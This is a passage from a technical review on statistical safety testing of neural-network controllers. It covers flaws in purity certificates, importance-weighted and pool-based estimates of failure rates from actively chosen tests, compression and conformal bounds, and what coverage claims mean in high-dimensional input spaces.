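A one-dimensional example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the labels are so finely mixed that slightly more than 1% of any stretch is wrong. A box chosen in advance would pass 688 tests only about 0.1% of the time. But if 20,000 samples are drawn across the input range, about 200 will have the wrong label, and a program that may place its cuts anywhere has about an 18% chance of finding 688 correct labels in a row between two wrong ones. A box around that run would look pure.

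Real trees have less freedom than this because they make only a few cuts and don't search every possible interval. But RF-ProVe may grow hundreds of trees, and with several inputs a box has more edges to adjust. The formula does not give the true chance of a false certificate, which depends on the network and the trees.

The shortcut affects the largest boxes. At R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, a box must contain at least 1,379 of the 20,000 training points to skip the new tests, so it typically covers about 7% of the input set or more. The proof of RF-ProVe's purity guarantee has the same gap, because it applies a bound for a fixed region to training points that were used to choose that region.

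The remedy is to draw new samples for every box, whatever its size, after the tree is complete. The boxes are then fixed, so the new samples satisfy the bound's conditions. This takes 1,379 network evaluations per box, or more with a joint correction, which is little computation for a step-wise property. If each test is a closed-loop simulation that takes minutes, the tester could instead set aside part of the original sample before growing any trees and use only that part for certification. The same set-aside points can check many boxes if the tester divides δ by the number of boxes checked.

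### Overlapping boxes

Even if every box is pure enough, the collection as a whole may not be. RF-ProVe removes a box only if it lies entirely inside another, so the remaining boxes can overlap. Marzari and colleagues' proof adds up their volumes as if they did not overlap.

Suppose every input in a square of side 1 belongs to the target set. Four boxes each contain this square and extend 1/99 beyond a different side, into a strip where no input belongs to the target set. Each box has an area of 100/99 and a purity of exactly 99%. Together, the boxes cover the good square and four bad strips, so the error of the collection is (4/99) / (1 + 4/99), or about 3.9%. This is higher than the 1% error of each box because all four boxes share the same good square, but each adds a separate bad strip.

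ε-ProVe does not have this problem, because halving never produces overlapping regions. For RF-ProVe, the tester can draw new samples uniformly from the combined area of the boxes and apply the bound once to the whole collection. All these samples must belong to the target set, which is a strict test when the error is around 0.3%. With 1,379 samples, such a collection would pass only about 1.6% of the time, although its true purity of 99.7% is above the required 99.5%. An interval that allows a few wrong labels would be more useful here.

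The experiments measured errors of 0.3%, with no sign that the overlaps or the reused samples caused serious problems on those tasks. But these results cover only a few networks and don't restore the general guarantee. Estimating a failure rate takes further care when earlier results decide where to test next.

### From 99% of a region to all of it

More samples can raise the certified purity, but the bound never reaches 100%. Marzari therefore tries to estimate how far the true minimum of a network value may lie below the smallest sampled one. The estimate uses extreme value theory, which predicts the tail of a distribution from its most extreme observations. The method subtracts a correction from the smallest sampled value, and the correction is larger when the lowest sampled values are farther apart.

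This correction removes the exception for 1% of the volume but adds an assumption about the shape of the tail. In Marzari's worked example, a small network's exact maximum output is 18.9. The largest sampled value was 18.8, and the correction raised the estimate to 18.83, still too low. Marzari combines these estimates with a verifier's linear bounds, which gave a safe upper limit of about 24.3 in the same example.

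A small unsafe pocket is harder to detect. If the margin is nearly constant across a region but drops sharply in 0.01% of it, 688 samples will miss the pocket about 93% of the time. When they do, the lowest sampled margins lie close together, so the correction is small and the estimated minimum stays well above zero.

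## Estimating failure rates from actively chosen tests

The bound from failure-free samples requires random tests from a region fixed in advance. Active learning concentrates tests where failures are expected, so the share of tests that fail depends on the search as well as on the controller. In the runway study, 57% of the actively chosen tests were misses, compared with about 0.6% expected in use. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* therefore reports the share of tests that fail, as a measure of how well the search finds failures, separately from the detector's estimated failure probability.

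### Why the usual intervals fail

In the toy problem, an unsafe box covers 0.2% of a unit square. Suppose a tester runs random inputs until one fails, then spends the rest of 1,000 tests on nearby inputs inside the box. On average, 57% of the tests fail. In 13.5% of such campaigns no test fails, and in a third of them at least 80% fail. For a campaign with 570 failures, the standard 95% interval runs from 54% to 60%, far above the 0.2% of the square that is unsafe.

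That interval assumes that every test has the same chance of failing as a random input, and that no result influences a later test. Choosing tests because they are likely to fail biases the estimate, and running more of them only narrows the interval around the wrong value. Using results to choose later tests also changes how much the estimate varies between campaigns. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the variance of a plain average then includes the covariance between each result and the earlier ones, which the standard formula omits.

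Conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a limit on its next one, has the same weakness. Suppose a surrogate predicts margins and the tester measures its errors at 99 random inputs. If the next input is also random, each of the 100 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1% chance of being the largest. Now suppose the surrogate is accurate except in one cell that covers 1% of the square, and an acquisition rule sends the next test there. There is a 37% chance that all 99 random inputs miss that cell, and the new error is then larger than every error measured before it.

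*Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) adapts conformal prediction to inputs that depend on a model fitted to earlier data. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) argues that this adaptation doesn't extend easily to most Bayesian optimisation, because it needs a formula for the probability of choosing each input. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that a valid version exists for any data distribution. They say the general version requires far too much computation, but they derive practical versions for some kinds of active learning. These guarantees apply to the model's next prediction rather than the controller's failure rate.

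### Weighting each failure

Importance weights remove the bias by counting a failure less if the tester was more likely to choose that input. If p(x) is how often input x occurs in the distribution of interest and q(x) is how often the tester chooses it, the estimated failure rate from n tests is

(1/n) · (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the tests that failed).

Suppose earlier tests have narrowed the search to a cell of area 0.01 that contains the whole unsafe box. For each new test, the tester tosses a coin and draws the input uniformly from the whole square on heads, or from the cell on tails. Draws from the square fail 0.2% of the time and draws from the cell fail 20%, so about 10.1% of all tests fail.

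The weights depend on the sampling density. A uniform draw has density 1 everywhere and a draw from the cell has density 100 inside it, so the combined density in the cell is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.5. If the aim is to estimate the unsafe share of the area, p is 1 and each failure counts as 1/50.5. The estimate then averages 10.1% / 50.5 = 0.2%, the correct value.

With 1,000 actively chosen tests, the standard error is about 0.019 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for 1,000 uniform tests. Uniform testing would need about 56,000 tests to reach the lower standard error.

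The same tests can also estimate the failure rate in use. If vehicles enter the unsafe box five times as often as uniform sampling would, p is 5 there, each failure gets a weight of 5/50.5, and the estimate is 1% on average.

The tester may change q after every test, as long as every input that could fail keeps some chance of being selected. Each weighted result then equals the true failure rate on average, whatever the earlier results were, so the mean of all the weighted results does too. The tester needs to record q when choosing each input, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

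### Why half the tests stay uniform

Drawing every test from the cell would lower the standard error further, to 0.013 points, but the estimate would include only failures inside the cell. Suppose a second unsafe box, with an area of 0.001, lies elsewhere in the square. The table gives the average estimate and its standard error for 1,000 tests.

| Where the tests come from | One unsafe box (truth: 0.2%) | Two unsafe boxes (truth: 0.3%) |
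|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 0.2% ± 0.14 | 0.3% ± 0.17 |
| Half the square, half the cell | 0.2% ± 0.019 | 0.3% ± 0.14 |
| Only the cell | 0.2% ± 0.013 | 0.2% ± 0.013 |

With two boxes, testing only the cell gives the estimate that looks most precise, but it is wrong. The mixed design is right on average but loses most of its advantage over uniform testing, because only a uniform draw can hit a failure in the second box. Each such failure has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, about 100 times that of a failure in the first box.

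A single campaign may not reveal this problem, because in 61% of campaigns no test hits the second box. The estimate then stays near 0.2%, and the standard error calculated from the results is still about 0.019 percentage points. The tester should therefore also report the uniform tests separately. If about 500 of them find no failure outside the cell, they show with 95% confidence only that the unsafe area outside the cell is less than 0.6% of the square.

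Drawing half the tests uniformly also keeps every weight at or below 2, so even with a badly chosen cell, the variance is at most about twice that of uniform testing.

### Rules that always take the top score

Most acquisition rules in the earlier sections run the input with the highest score. Every other input then has zero probability of being chosen, so there are no usable weights, and no later calculation can recover what the untested inputs would have contributed to the estimate.

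Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make any such rule usable. The tester can draw inputs at random with probabilities that increase with their scores, or pick an input uniformly at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise take the top-scoring one.

*Bayesian Safety Validation* samples from its acquisition scores and weights the results when the same input can pass or fail. For systems that always give the same result for the same input, it uses the surrogate's predictions instead of weighting the test results. It predicts pass or fail at each point of a 500 × 500 grid and adds up how often the inputs predicted to fail occur in use. This can be very efficient when the surrogate is accurate, but a failure region that the surrogate misses adds nothing to the estimate.

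### Choosing from a pool

Selection probabilities are easy to calculate when the tester chooses from a finite pool of random inputs. However, an input leaves the pool once the tester has run it, so each choice changes the probabilities for the next. Farquhar and colleagues show that simple importance weights are then wrong even on average. Their corrected estimator, called LURE, gives the m-th test the weight

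v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where N is the size of the pool, M is the number of tests and q is the probability with which the tester picked that input. The estimated failure rate is the average of v times the result, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

Suppose a tester plans 100 tests from a pool of 1,000 inputs, and each time picks the top-scoring input with probability one half and otherwise draws one uniformly at random. On the first test, the top-scoring input has q = 0.5005 and a weight of 0.10. Any other input has q = 0.0005 and a weight of 1.90. If every choice were uniform, or if the tester tested the whole pool, all the weights would be 1.

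Inputs that can never be selected still bias the estimate. If the rule never selects 50 of the 1,000 inputs and two of those 50 would fail, the estimate is too low by 2/1,000, or 0.2 percentage points, on average.

The weights recover the failure share of the pool, which is itself only a sample. A pool of 1,000 random points from the unit square contains no unsafe input 13.5% of the time, in which case no estimator can find one. Adding an input to the pool doesn't require a simulation, so the pool can be much larger. With a million inputs, its sampling error falls below 0.005 percentage points.

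*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) applies LURE to trained models and studies which inputs are best to test. In theory, the tester should choose each input with probability proportional to its expected loss, which for a pass/fail requirement is its probability of failing. A failure predictor trained on weaker agents could estimate these probabilities for a controller. Boundary rules have a different goal and may waste tests, because an input with a 50% chance of failing contributes less to the failure rate than one that almost certainly fails.

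On two image collections, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, it needed about half. The results depended heavily on the predictor used to choose the tests. When Kossen and colleagues trained a network on only 250 images and used its own uncertainty to choose the tests, the estimates were worse than with random testing. The network was confidently wrong on some images, so the method rarely chose them. A random forest, a different type of model that needs less compute, gave the best results on that task because its mistakes differed from the network's.

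Kossen and colleagues give every input a minimum chance of selection so that no weight becomes extreme. Their savings in tests may not carry over to controllers, because a good controller usually fails much less often than an image classifier. A predictor that finds nearly all the failures could save far more tests, but one that misses a region of failures could save almost none.

### A fresh random test set

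The simplest remedy is to finish the search and then run a new set of random tests. If k of n tests fail, an upper limit ε on the failure rate with confidence 1 − δ comes from solving

(probability of at most k failures in n tests at failure rate ε) = δ.

Two failures in 1,000 fresh tests give an upper limit of 0.63% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The calculation needs no weights or surrogate, and it is valid however the tester chose the earlier inputs. But it does not use the earlier results, and if the developer changes the controller in response to the new failures, those tests no longer count as fresh.

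*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses this calculation to check a map of safe starting states. Its main example is a system with nine state variables in which three cars must avoid one another. A neural network predicts a margin for every starting state, and the map labels a state safe if its predicted margin is above a chosen level. Raising the level shrinks the set of states labelled safe but usually makes it more reliable. The tester draws random states from that set, simulates the system from each one and counts the failures.

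An earlier method by the same researchers raised the level until no sampled state failed, so a few bad predictions could remove a large part of the map. Accepting some failures lowered the guaranteed safe share of the labelled set from 99.999% to 99.974%, but increased the set's volume from 0.56 to 0.81. The chance that a guarantee was wrong was at most 10^−16, so a tester could try a thousand levels and still keep the total risk negligible.

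This approach is a form of scenario optimisation, which derives guarantees from randomly drawn cases. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction, which uses a separate calibration set, reduces to the same calculation. A tester can fix the level and count the failures, or fix the number of failures allowed and calculate the level. Either way, the samples must be random and independent.

### Guarantees from a small chosen subset

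Compression bounds use the same data for learning and for the guarantee. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents the Pick-to-Learn method for controllers. The method starts with N random cases and an initial design. It finds the case on which the current design does worst, adds it to a training set and retrains. It repeats this until the design meets the requirement on every case outside the training set.

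If the training set is still small at the end, the design probably works on new cases too. A new case that violated the requirement would have made the method select another point, and few of the many available cases did that. This reasoning holds only if removing cases that the method did not select leaves its selection unchanged, a property called preference. Pick-to-Learn gives any training algorithm this property.

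If the method selects k cases, the upper limit ε on the failure rate solves

C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) / Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k) = δ/N,

where the sum runs from m = k to N − 1 and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from N. With 1,000 cases and 99% confidence, selecting 20 gives a limit of about 3.9%, and selecting 50 gives about 7.8%.

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) notes that the original guarantee holds only if no errors remain among the unselected cases. Paccagnan and colleagues relax this requirement by adding the number of remaining errors to k. A run with 20 selected cases and 30 remaining errors therefore also gets a limit of 7.8%.

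The formula can hardly be improved without knowing more about the learning algorithm than that it has the preference property. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) constructs examples in which the limit fails with a probability as close to δ as desired.

Pick-to-Learn trains on a small subset of the N cases but requires testing the design on all of them. It therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests, which is a drawback when simulations are slow.

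### Approximate Pick-to-Learn

Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn*, replace most of these results with predictions. They improve a map that predicts, for each starting state, whether a fixed learned controller will succeed. The map h gives a margin, and its error at a state is 1 if the sign is wrong and 0 if it is right. The method works as follows:

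1. Draw a large pool of random states without simulating them.
2. Simulate a separate calibration set of random states, so that the map's true error is known at each of them.
3. Give each state a guess a(x) at the map's error. One version uses 1 − |h(x)|/max|h|, which is close to 1 near the predicted boundary.
4. At each calibration state, divide the gap between the guess and the true error by a scale μ(x). Take a high quantile of these ratios, λ, and give every state in the pool the adjusted score a(x) + λμ(x).
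5. If the highest adjusted score in the pool is below a threshold ω, stop. Otherwise simulate that state, add it to the training data, refit the map and return to step 3.

The theorem combines two limits. The compression bound covers states whose adjusted score is still high, and conformal prediction covers states where the score is low but the map is wrong. With confidence 1 − β − δ, the share of states with the wrong sign is at most

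ε(|Q|, δ) + α + ε_α,

where |Q| is the number of states chosen from the pool, α is the share of all states at which the map may be wrong despite a low adjusted score, and ε_α is an allowance for the limited size of the calibration set.

This limit applies to the map's errors, not to the controller's failure rate. If a map labels 30% of the states unsafe and mislabels at most 10% of all states, the true unsafe share is between 20% and 40%. A 10% limit would be almost useless for a controller that fails in 0.2% of the input set.

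### Results from drone racing

Deglurkar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that must overtake another on the way to a gate. The full state has 12 dimensions, but the experiments varied only two, three or four of them and fixed the rest. The baselines were Lin and Bansal's two methods, with several settings for the one that allows failures.

| Dimensions varied | Limit from Approximate Pick-to-Learn | Part from conformal prediction | Limits from the baselines |
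|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.099–0.100 | 0.08 | 0.003–0.096 |
| 3 | 0.169–0.172 | 0.15 | 0.003–0.160 |
| 4 | 0.212 | 0.20 | 0.015–0.203 |

The new method's limit was higher than every baseline's in every experiment. The comparison is not quite fair, because the baselines limit only the share of unsafe states inside the set labelled safe, while the new limit also covers safe states labelled unsafe. Most of the new limit comes from α and ε_α, which the researchers chose beforehand, using looser values in higher dimensions.

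Approximate Pick-to-Learn was more accurate than the baselines and needed fewer simulations than all of them except the smallest version of the one that accepts failures. That version wrongly excluded more safe states. The baselines can only move the level of the original map, which works badly where the map has the wrong shape. Approximate Pick-to-Learn can redraw the boundary, and it balanced the two kinds of error better.

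In two dimensions, the published limit implies that the method chose just under 40 states from the pool. Adding the 112 calibration states and 40 initial states gives about 190 simulations, so only about a fifth of the tests were actively chosen. The comparisons exclude runs that had not stopped after 70 rounds.

Choosing states near the boundary took about as many tests as choosing them at random, but tended to produce more accurate maps. Deglurkar and colleagues attribute the similar numbers to the calibration set and to how much the map learns from each sample. A simpler explanation may be that the settings determine when the scores fall below the threshold of 0.3. Scores near the boundary would otherwise never have fallen below it, so the team multiplied a(x) by another 0.95 in every round. They also set μ(x) to 0.1 · a(x), so the ratio in step 4 is a/(0.1a) = 10 at any calibration state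 where the map is right. Once at most four of the 112 calibration states are wrong, λ is 10 and the adjusted score is 2a. Since the largest a starts near 1, the score drops below 0.3 after 37 rounds under either selection rule.

### One calibration set for every round

Deglurkar and colleagues drew the calibration set once and reused it in every round. They argue that the map depends only weakly on this set, because the map's training data come from the pool. But the conformal guarantee applies to a map chosen independently of the calibration set, and here the set helps determine when the method stops and therefore which map it returns. The published proof does not account for this dependence. Drawing a new calibration set in each of 38 rounds would take more than 4,000 simulations.

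In this experiment, a smaller correction is enough. Because μ is proportional to a, changing λ multiplies every score by the same factor and never changes which state the method selects next. The calibration set therefore affects only the stopping round. Correcting for all 70 possible rounds raises the conformal part in two dimensions from 0.08 to about 0.12, and the total from 0.10 to about 0.14. With a different choice of μ, the calibration set could also affect which states the method selects, and this correction would not be enough.

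A fresh test set would give a tighter limit with the same number of simulations. The tester could run a fixed number of rounds without a calibration set, then check the finished map on 112 new random states. If the map were wrong on four of them, the upper limit on its error rate would be 7.0% with 90% confidence, lower than both the published 9.9% and the corrected figure.

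## What coverage claims can mean in many dimensions

A limit from fresh random tests holds whether a controller has two inputs or two hundred. Testers often also want to claim that their tests have covered the input set, but "coverage" can refer to several largely unrelated quantities. For example, *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) uses active learning to test a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The paper says the search can "cover the entire input space" with few tests, but it gives no measure of coverage, and its maps vary only two settings at a time, such as the camera's brightness and contrast.

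### Six kinds of coverage

Suppose a tester divides the toy problem's unit square into 100 equal cells and runs one test at the centre of each. The unsafe box lies between the cell centres, so every test passes.

| Kind of coverage | Result for these 100 tests |
|---|---|
| Grid cells visited | 100% |
| Distance to the nearest test | At most 0.05 in each coordinate |
| Share of volume proved safe | 0%, without a verifier or a known limit on how fast the margin changes |
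| Share of the unsafe region found | 0% |
| Probability mass (how often inputs in use fall in the tested or proved regions) | Unknown without the operating distribution |
| Neurons activated | Possibly 100% |

A tester can visit every cell and still find none of the unsafe region. Visited cells, distances and activated neurons are easy to report because the tester can calculate them without knowing where the failures are. The share of the unsafe region found is usually more interesting, but the tester can calculate it only if the whole unsafe region is already known, as in a benchmark.

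Even for proofs, the coverage percentage depends on how it is measured. Proofs might cover 92% of the area of the input space but only 60% of the situations that vehicles encounter in use.

### When passing tests amount to a proof

Tests that pass can prove safety if the tester knows how fast the margin can change. A Lipschitz constant L bounds this rate, so the margins at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. If a test returns a margin m, the margin at distance r from the tested input is at least m − L·r, so every input closer than m/L is safe.

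If we measure the distance between two inputs by the largest difference in any one coordinate, each test clears a cube. With m = 0.5 and L = 10, the cube extends 0.05 in each direction and has sides of 0.1. If all 100 tests in the unit square returned margins of at least 0.5, they would rule out a negative margin anywhere in the square. This can't happen in the toy problem if L is correct. Either a test near the unsafe box returns a smaller margin, or the margin drops faster than L = 10 allows.

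The earlier two-neuron network, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), is a case where this works well. Its slope is never more than 1, so L = 1. For the requirement that f(x) is at most 0.6, three tests prove the whole range from 0 to 1:

- At x = 0, the margin is 0.6, which clears everything up to 0.6.
- At x = 0.7, the margin is 0.1, which clears 0.6 to 0.8.
- At x = 0.9, the margin is 0.1, which clears 0.8 to 1.

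Branch and bound with interval bounds took 17 calculations to prove the same thing.

L is hard to find. A simple way to estimate it is to take the largest factor by which each layer can amplify a change in its input, and multiply these factors together. For this network, that gives L = 2, twice the true value, and the proof then takes seven tests. In twelve dimensions, doubling L multiplies the number of tests by 2^12, or 4,096.

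The Lipschitz constant L can be much larger for closed-loop margins because differences between runs can compound over time. If the distance between two runs can grow by 10% at each step, it can grow by a factor of about 117 over 50 steps. If the controller switches between discrete actions and the margin jumps, no finite L exists.

Tests alone can't establish L either. The steepest slope between tested inputs is only a lower bound on L, because the margin could drop more steeply somewhere in between. If the tester uses this slope as L, the result is an estimate, not a proof.

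### The same arithmetic in twelve dimensions

Dividing each axis into ten parts gives cubes with sides of 0.1, so covering twelve dimensions takes 10^12 tests. At a millisecond per test, that is about 32 years. If distance is measured in a straight line, each test clears a ball 0.1 wide instead of a cube, and a grid fine enough to leave no gaps between the balls would need about 3 × 10^18 tests.

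The bound from failure-free samples doesn't have this problem, since 6,905 passing tests limit the unsafe volume to 0.1% in any number of dimensions, with 99.9% confidence. But the same 0.1% can describe very different failures:

| Inputs | Tests for the Lipschitz proof | Tests for the 0.1% bound | Side of a cube with 0.1% of the volume | Volume of a cube of side 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 6,905 | 0.03 | 1% |
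| 6 | 10^6 | 6,905 | 0.32 | 10^−6 |
| 12 | 10^12 | 6,905 | 0.56 | 10^−12 |
| 17 | 10^17 | 6,905 | 0.67 | 10^−17 |

In twelve dimensions, a failure region with 0.1% of the volume can be a cube that spans 56% of every axis. A cubic failure region that spans 10% of every axis, which would be easy to find in two dimensions, has only 10^−12 of the volume. Random testing would need about 3 × 10^12 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it.

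With m = 0.5 and L = 10, the 6,905 tests prove at most 6,905 × 10^−12 of a twelve-dimensional box safe, or about seven billionths. At least half of all inputs in the box differ from every test by more than 0.22 in at least one coordinate.

In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) estimated, in four and six dimensions, the starting states from which a vehicle settles on a path without breaking its limits. The controller is a formula, but a trained network produces the estimates. Each estimate has a verified inner part and a larger outer part that they tested only on samples.

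| Task | State variables | Safe region covered by the verified part | Safe region covered by the full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle on a circle | 4 | 6.4% | 72.0% |
| Unicycle on a wavy path | 4 | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 6 | 0.0% | 19.1% |

The team then checked the combined estimates from four training runs against a million new random states for each task. In each task, the combined estimate wrongly included one of these states. Wrongly included states therefore take up at most 0.0017% of the box in each of the three tasks, with a one-in-a-million chance that this bound is wrong, leaving aside numerical errors in the simulation.

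The error limit is just as tight for the quadrotor, but the estimate contains much less of the safe region. The limit also allows a wider failure region for the quadrotor, because a cube with 0.0017% of the volume spans 6% of each axis in four dimensions and 16% in six.

### Reachable states and the input box

A trained controller may reach only a small part of its input box. If its states stay within half the range of each of twelve inputs, they occupy at most 0.5^12, or about 0.024%, of the box's volume. Every one of these states could therefore be unsafe even if a proof shows that at most 0.1% of the box is unsafe.

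The reachable part can be even thinner than that. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, the states reached during training lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the state space. The surface of a cylinder, for example, sits in three dimensions but has no volume, and an angle and a height are enough to locate any point on it. In the theorem, the upper limit on the surface's dimension grows in proportion to the number of action variables (six joint torques for the simulated robot Cheetah) and doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

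Tiwari and colleagues found low-dimensional structure consistent with this limit in four simulated robot tasks. The proof assumes a fixed starting state, smooth dynamics without random disturbances, and a very wide network with one hidden layer, which they approximate as linear in its weights. A tester also can't use the proof to locate the surface, and the controller may reach states outside that surface if there is wind or the starting state varies.

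For closed-loop properties, the practical approach is to sample starting states and disturbances and let the simulator produce the later states. This avoids testing observations that no run would produce. After retraining, the tester has to sample again, even if the input box and requirement are unchanged, because the new controller may reach different states.

### Images have no useful box

The problem is extreme for image controllers. Limiting every pixel to values from 0 to 255 defines a box, but natural images are a tiny part of it, as Tiwari and colleagues point out, and an image drawn uniformly from the box looks like static. A bound on the unsafe share of this box therefore gives almost no information about real camera pictures.

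An early way around this was to measure coverage over the physical states behind the images. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, did this for image controllers that balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart and drive a car up a hill. These systems have only two or four state variables. In the version of the method that compares trajectories, the steps are:

1. Train several small networks to imitate the image controller, each for part of the starting states. They receive the state itself instead of an image.
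2. Use a closed-loop verifier to bound where the small networks can take the system.
3. Run both kinds of controller from 60 random starts in each region and record the largest distance between each pair of trajectories.
4. Widen the verifier's bounds by the 58th smallest of these 60 distances. If the widened bounds lie inside the goal set at the final step, label those starting states safe.

| Task | Safe cells certified, sampling alone | Safe cells certified, this method | Certified cells that were safe |
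|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 79% | 99.9% |
| Car on a hill | 47% | 72% | 97.9% |
| Cart and pole | 67% | 75% | 100% |

Geng and colleagues also used samples for their reference answers, counting a cell as safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal. Their method assumes that each state always produces the same image. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before generating the image, the share of safe cells that the method certified fell from 79% to 53%.

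According to the theorem, there is at least a 95% probability that the widened bounds contain all the image controller's trajectories from a region. Conformal prediction supports only the weaker claim that the bounds have this probability of containing the trajectory from one new random start. Suppose the two controllers agree perfectly from 99% of starts and differ greatly from the other 1%. The 58th smallest distance is then zero in about 98% of cases, so the bounds don't widen and can miss the trajectories from that 1%. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

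*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* uses an image generator that takes the state and ten extra numbers representing variations such as lighting and road texture. The method samples starting states and, for each one, verifies the controller against every image the generator could produce. The coverage claim is therefore probabilistic over starting states and worst-case over generated images.

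If v of N sampled starts pass verification, the guaranteed share of safe starts is

v/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N),

with confidence 1 − δ. With 2,000 starts, as in the experiments, this gives at most 97.0% at 95% confidence, even if every start passes. The bound from failure-free samples would give 99.85% for the same result.

The guarantee also assumes that every real image is close to one that the generator can produce. The study argues that this holds given enough training data and a rich enough generator, but it doesn't measure the largest gap between a real image and the closest generated one. For example, the success rate of the taxiing system that He and colleagues tested dropped sharply after 1 p.m., when the aircraft's wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. A generator trained only on morning pictures might never produce that shadow, in which case the verifier would not check images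 that contain it.

The images themselves were also small, at 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. Verifying the controller for high-resolution pictures remains an open problem.

### When only a few inputs matter

Having many inputs is less of a problem if most of them hardly affect the margin. Suppose two of twelve inputs matter as much as before, while each of the other ten can change the margin by at most 0.01 over its whole range, or by at most 0.1 together. A test with a margin of 0.5 then has 0.4 left for the two important inputs, which is enough to prove safety up to 0.04 away in each direction. Thirteen such tests per important input, or 169 in total, would cover the whole twelve-dimensional space, compared with 10^12 without this knowledge.

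The effective dimension is the number of inputs that really matter. Tests can suggest that it is low but can't prove it, because an input may matter only in combination with another. For example, a gust that has no effect on a car on dry asphalt could push it off an icy road.

Gaussian processes depend on a similar assumption. The squared distance between two random points in a d-dimensional unit cube averages d/6. For points that far apart, a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.2 equals 0.016 in two dimensions and about 10^−11 in twelve. In twelve dimensions, a test therefore gives the surrogate almost no information about most other inputs.

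Increasing the length scale in proportion to √d, here from 0.2 to 0.49, keeps the kernel at 0.016. Distant tests can then inform the surrogate again, but only if we assume that the margin changes more slowly along each axis. That may be reasonable for the main trend in the margin but not for a small pocket of failures.

A surrogate can also help find failures without being accurate everywhere. In the driving task of Parashar and colleagues, guided testing beat random testing even though each scenario was described by 384 numbers. This suggests that search can work in many dimensions, but it doesn't measure how much of the unsafe region the search found.

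### An adaptive search checked against a full grid

Testers rarely know what an adaptive search missed. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) could check what theirs missed because they also ran every point of their test grid. The controller performs a J-turn, in which a car driving backwards spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards. Language-model agents had tuned its sequence of commands, so it is a learned controller, though not one trained by reinforcement learning.

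The grid varied six settings, giving 1,152 combinations: four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the manoeuvre, four reverse speeds and three headings at which the controller switches phase, two times of day, and three lengths of the run after the manoeuvre. A trial passed if the car turned to within 10 degrees of the target and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 195 trials, or 16.9%, passed.

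The search didn't use a surrogate. It first tested the corners of the grid, then repeatedly tested halfway between points with different results. Next, it tried points in the middle of the grid and tested every neighbour of each accepted trial. Replaying it on the recorded results gave these figures, of which the last follows from the published counts:

| What the search covered | Share |
|---|---|
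| Levels of each setting | 100% |
| Grid points | 54.8% (631 of 1,152) |
| Accepted trials | 92.8% (181 of 195) |
| Rejected trials | 47.0% (450 of 957) |

The 100% figure is almost meaningless because no setting has more than four levels, so four well-chosen trials could include every level at least once. Chandra Shekar and colleagues note that only the share of the failure boundary found, also 92.8%, shows what the search missed.

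A random choice of 631 trials would be expected to find about 107 of the accepted trials and 524 of the rejected ones. The search was much better than random testing at mapping where the manoeuvre works, but it found fewer rejected trials, which makes sense because it was designed to trace safe zones.

All 14 missed trials were in two small islands of success at high reverse speeds. One island had 12 accepted trials among 96 grid points. The search tested 36 of those points, and all failed. A random choice of 36 points would have missed all 12 accepted trials only about 0.2% of the time, so the search's fixed pattern was a bigger problem than the number of tests.

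Missing an island of success only makes the map too cautious. But a search that traced failures in the same way could also miss a small island of failure inside a safe region, which would be much worse. Chandra Shekar and colleagues recommend testing the interior of the grid more densely when such islands matter.

The grid also has a lower effective dimension than it seems. Time of day and the length of the run afterwards made almost no difference to acceptance, which was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night. Without those two settings, only 192 combinations remain.

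Even so, if the two settings had no effect and the simulator were perfectly repeatable, accepted trials would come in groups of six, one for each combination of the two settings. But 195 is not a multiple of six, so some conditions must have produced both passes and failures. Either the settings had some effect, or results varied randomly between runs, or both. The team ran each grid point only once, so even the full grid doesn't show which.

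### Neurons activated

Another way to avoid a huge input space is to measure coverage inside the network. In 2017, DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where developers measure how much of a program's code their tests execute.

The analogy is weak because a neuron can be active for both safe and unsafe inputs. In the two-neuron network, a test at x = 0.8 gives neuron outputs of 0.8 and 0.3. Both exceed a threshold of zero, so this one test reaches 100% neuron coverage, regardless of the requirement or where the network violates it.

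Later criteria are more detailed. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists others based on paths through the network or on activation over time.

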